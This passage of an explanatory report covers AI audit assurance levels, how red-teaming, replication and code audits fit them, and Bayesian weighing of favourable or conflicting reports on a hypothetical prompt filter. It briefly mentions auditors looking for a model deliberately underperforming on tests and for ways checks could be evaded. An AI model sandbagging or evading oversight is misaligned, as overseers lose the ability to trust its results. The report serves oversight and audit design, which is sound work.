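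| Level | What the auditor still has to assume | Typical access | Time and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | The company's statements are true | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information about it | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Some of the internal workings of key systems, test logs, safety documents, incident records and staff | Several months; $1 million or more |
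| AAL-3 (high) | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | All models and training data, with authority to examine any system or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Tamper-evident records of all computing, and inspections at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

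Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

An AAL-1 auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, does limited red-teaming and reads the documents the company provides. This can reveal obvious failures, but not a gap between what the documents describe and what staff do. At AAL-2, auditors also rerun a sample of the company's tests, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and confirm that they are examining the model customers use. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but a company that set out to hide something probably still could.

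AAL-3 auditors stay for years and follow major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that a well-funded company or government is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control and suggest that such audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The higher assurance levels also cover more of the company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. For example, a company might put a good filter on its public chatbot but let staff use a more powerful model without one. An auditor who examined only the chatbot could correctly report that its safeguards worked, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the company had its risks under control.

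### Why the top two levels are out of reach

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become so by the middle of the year, if auditors agreed on methods and companies invested in ways to protect their secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They thought large investments might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible late that year, but they were unsure of both dates.

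One obstacle is proving that the company has left nothing out. To rule out a secret model, auditors have to account for the company's computing power and show that none of it went into an undisclosed training run, which Brundage and colleagues say is technically hard to do well. Another obstacle is letting auditors examine valuable models without being able to leak or copy them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the auditor's tests, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

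AAL-4 would also require auditors to test the hardware itself, sometimes by destroying samples to look for tampering. Some of the obstacles are institutional. AAL-3 requires funding from someone other than the company and an oversight body that receives the full reports. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A signatory could keep its promise under the accord with an AAL-1 audit or something weaker.

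### Where the three checks fit

The assurance levels apply to audits of companies, and Brundage and colleagues do not mention source-code audits when they describe the levels, so checks on a single tool match them only roughly.

Academic researchers replicating results on a guard model can often download all its weights, which is more than an AAL-1 auditor usually gets. But they can't see the company's internal test records or find out whether it sells the same version to customers. Most academic replication therefore provides strong evidence about one model but doesn't reach even AAL-1 for the company. Reproduction becomes part of an AAL-2 audit if the company lets outsiders rerun its internal tests.

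Commissioned red-teaming is closest to AAL-1. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example, because OpenAI supplied several versions, some with the classifiers switched off, and the work took less than three weeks. However, the test covered only biological risks, and an AAL-1 audit would normally cover more than one kind of risk. More red-teaming does not necessarily raise the level, because a team could attack the same product for a year and still have to trust the company about everything else.

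Code audits are the hardest check to match to an assurance level. AAL-4 requires techniques such as formal verification and remote attestation, which Trail of Bits examined for WhatsApp. Using these techniques on one service or library supports a very firm conclusion about that component, but does not give AAL-4 assurance about the company.

### Adding up favourable reports

Two favourable reports give a customer more confidence than one, but how much more depends on whether the same mistake could have produced both.

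Suppose a bank wants to know whether the hypothetical prompt filter really blocks about 99% of the attacks the bank is likely to face. All the numbers in this example are invented. The bank starts with even odds that the claim is true. It thinks a test would give a favourable result 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a favourable report:

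new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

The report multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, raising them from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If a second team then tests the filter on its own new prompts and also reports a good result, the odds quadruple again, to 16:1.

If the second team uses the same prompts as the first, its report is much weaker evidence. When a poor filter does well in a test, it is probably because the prompts were too easy or were in its training data, so the filter will probably do well on them again. After one favourable report, the bank might expect a second favourable report on the same prompts 95% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false. The second report would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by only about 1.2.

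Rerunning the developer's code on the developer's data adds even less. The bank might expect the rerun to match the earlier result 98% of the time if the claim is true and 95% if it is false.

| Evidence | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One favourable report | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| A second report, using new prompts | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| A second report, using the same prompts | 4.75 to 1 | 83% |
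| A second report, rerunning the developer's code and data | 4.1 to 1 | 80% |

The last three rows are alternatives, each added to the first favourable report. A rerun would be more valuable if the bank suspected that the developer had miscounted or made up the original figure, because the rerun could rule that out.

Reports can share other sources of error. Two red teams may use the same library of attacks, or the same program to grade the answers. Two AAL-1 audits by rival firms rely on the company's word about which version it supplied. If the company gave both firms a more cautious version than it sells, both reports will be misleading. The bank can ask each assessor where the prompts came from, who or what graded the answers, and how the assessor confirmed the version. If the assessors' replies are the same, the bank should treat the two reports as little more evidence than one.

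The board committees under the accord could easily run into this problem. They will hear from an internal team and an external auditor, and if the auditor has only reviewed the internal team's results, two favourable reports will be hardly more informative than one.

The bank has to combine reports on different claims differently. Suppose it is 90% sure that the filter's published figures hold up, 80% sure that the filter resists determined attackers and 90% sure that its code is sound. The bank needs all three claims to be true. If they are unrelated, the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%. If they are related, it is between 60% and 80%. Three good reports can therefore leave a substantial chance that at least one of the claims is false.

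### When checks disagree

Suppose auditors find nothing wrong with the filter's source code, and a month later a university group reports that the filter missed 90 of 135 new attacks. The two results are compatible because the code audit did not test the guard model's judgement. The bank should keep its confidence in the code and lower its confidence in the 99% figure.

The clean audit barely offsets the bad test, because auditors would be nearly as likely to approve the code of a poor filter as that of a good one. Chance cannot explain the result either, since a filter that blocked 99% of such attacks would miss one or two out of 135. The bank should still rule out differences in version, settings and grading, and check that the prompts resemble the attacks it expects. If these checks find no problems, the claim is false for attacks of that kind, even if many reports on other prompts are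 favourable.

The code audit can still help explain the failure. If the auditors noted that the program cuts off long prompts, and most of the missed attacks were long, the maker may be able to fix the problem with a small change to the code. If the guard model received the full prompts and misclassified them, the maker will probably have to retrain it, and another code audit would be a waste of money.

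Disagreements between red teams need different treatment. Suppose one team attacks the filter for a week and never gets through, and another finds an attack that works 60% of the time. The bank should not average these into a 30% success rate, because an attacker can choose which method to use. Once someone has confirmed the successful attack on the version the bank uses, the bank should assume that a capable attacker could find it too. The first team's result still suggests that the attack is not obvious. If the teams tested different versions, both may be right, and the bank needs to know which version came later.

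A filter can also do well against a red team and badly in a code audit. Testers who can only send prompts are unlikely to notice that the filter stores customers' messages in an unprotected log. The strong red-team result does not make that flaw less serious, but the way the bank uses the filter can, since an exposed log matters less on a machine that only two administrators can reach than on one connected to the internet.

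Sometimes the maker publishes one good report and refuses another check. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company denies them access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. The bank can do the same. Suppose one favourable report has put the odds that the filter is good at 4 to 1, and the maker then refuses a test on new prompts. If makers of good filters would refuse 20% of the time and makers of poor ones 50% (again, invented numbers), the refusal lowers the odds to 1.6 to 1, or about 62%. The bank's confidence should fall much less if the maker has a believable reason, such as that the test would expose other customers' data, especially if the maker offers a safer way to run it.
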